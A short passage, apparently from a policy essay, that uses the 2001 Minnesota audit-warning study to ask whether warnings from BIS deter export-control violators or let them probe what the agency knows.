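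In an earlier trial, Minnesota told randomly chosen taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Joel Slemrod and colleagues found in 2001 that people with low and middle incomes then reported more income on average, while those with high incomes reported less. One explanation is that wealthy taxpayers with good advisers saw the coming audit as a negotiation and opened with a low offer. A smuggling network with a lawyer might also use a warning to learn what BIS knows.

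There seems to be no comparable trial in export control, and BIS doesn't appear to publish how many companies break the rules again after it warns them. The taxpayers in the Denmark and Minnesota trials also had to file another return the next year under the same name.
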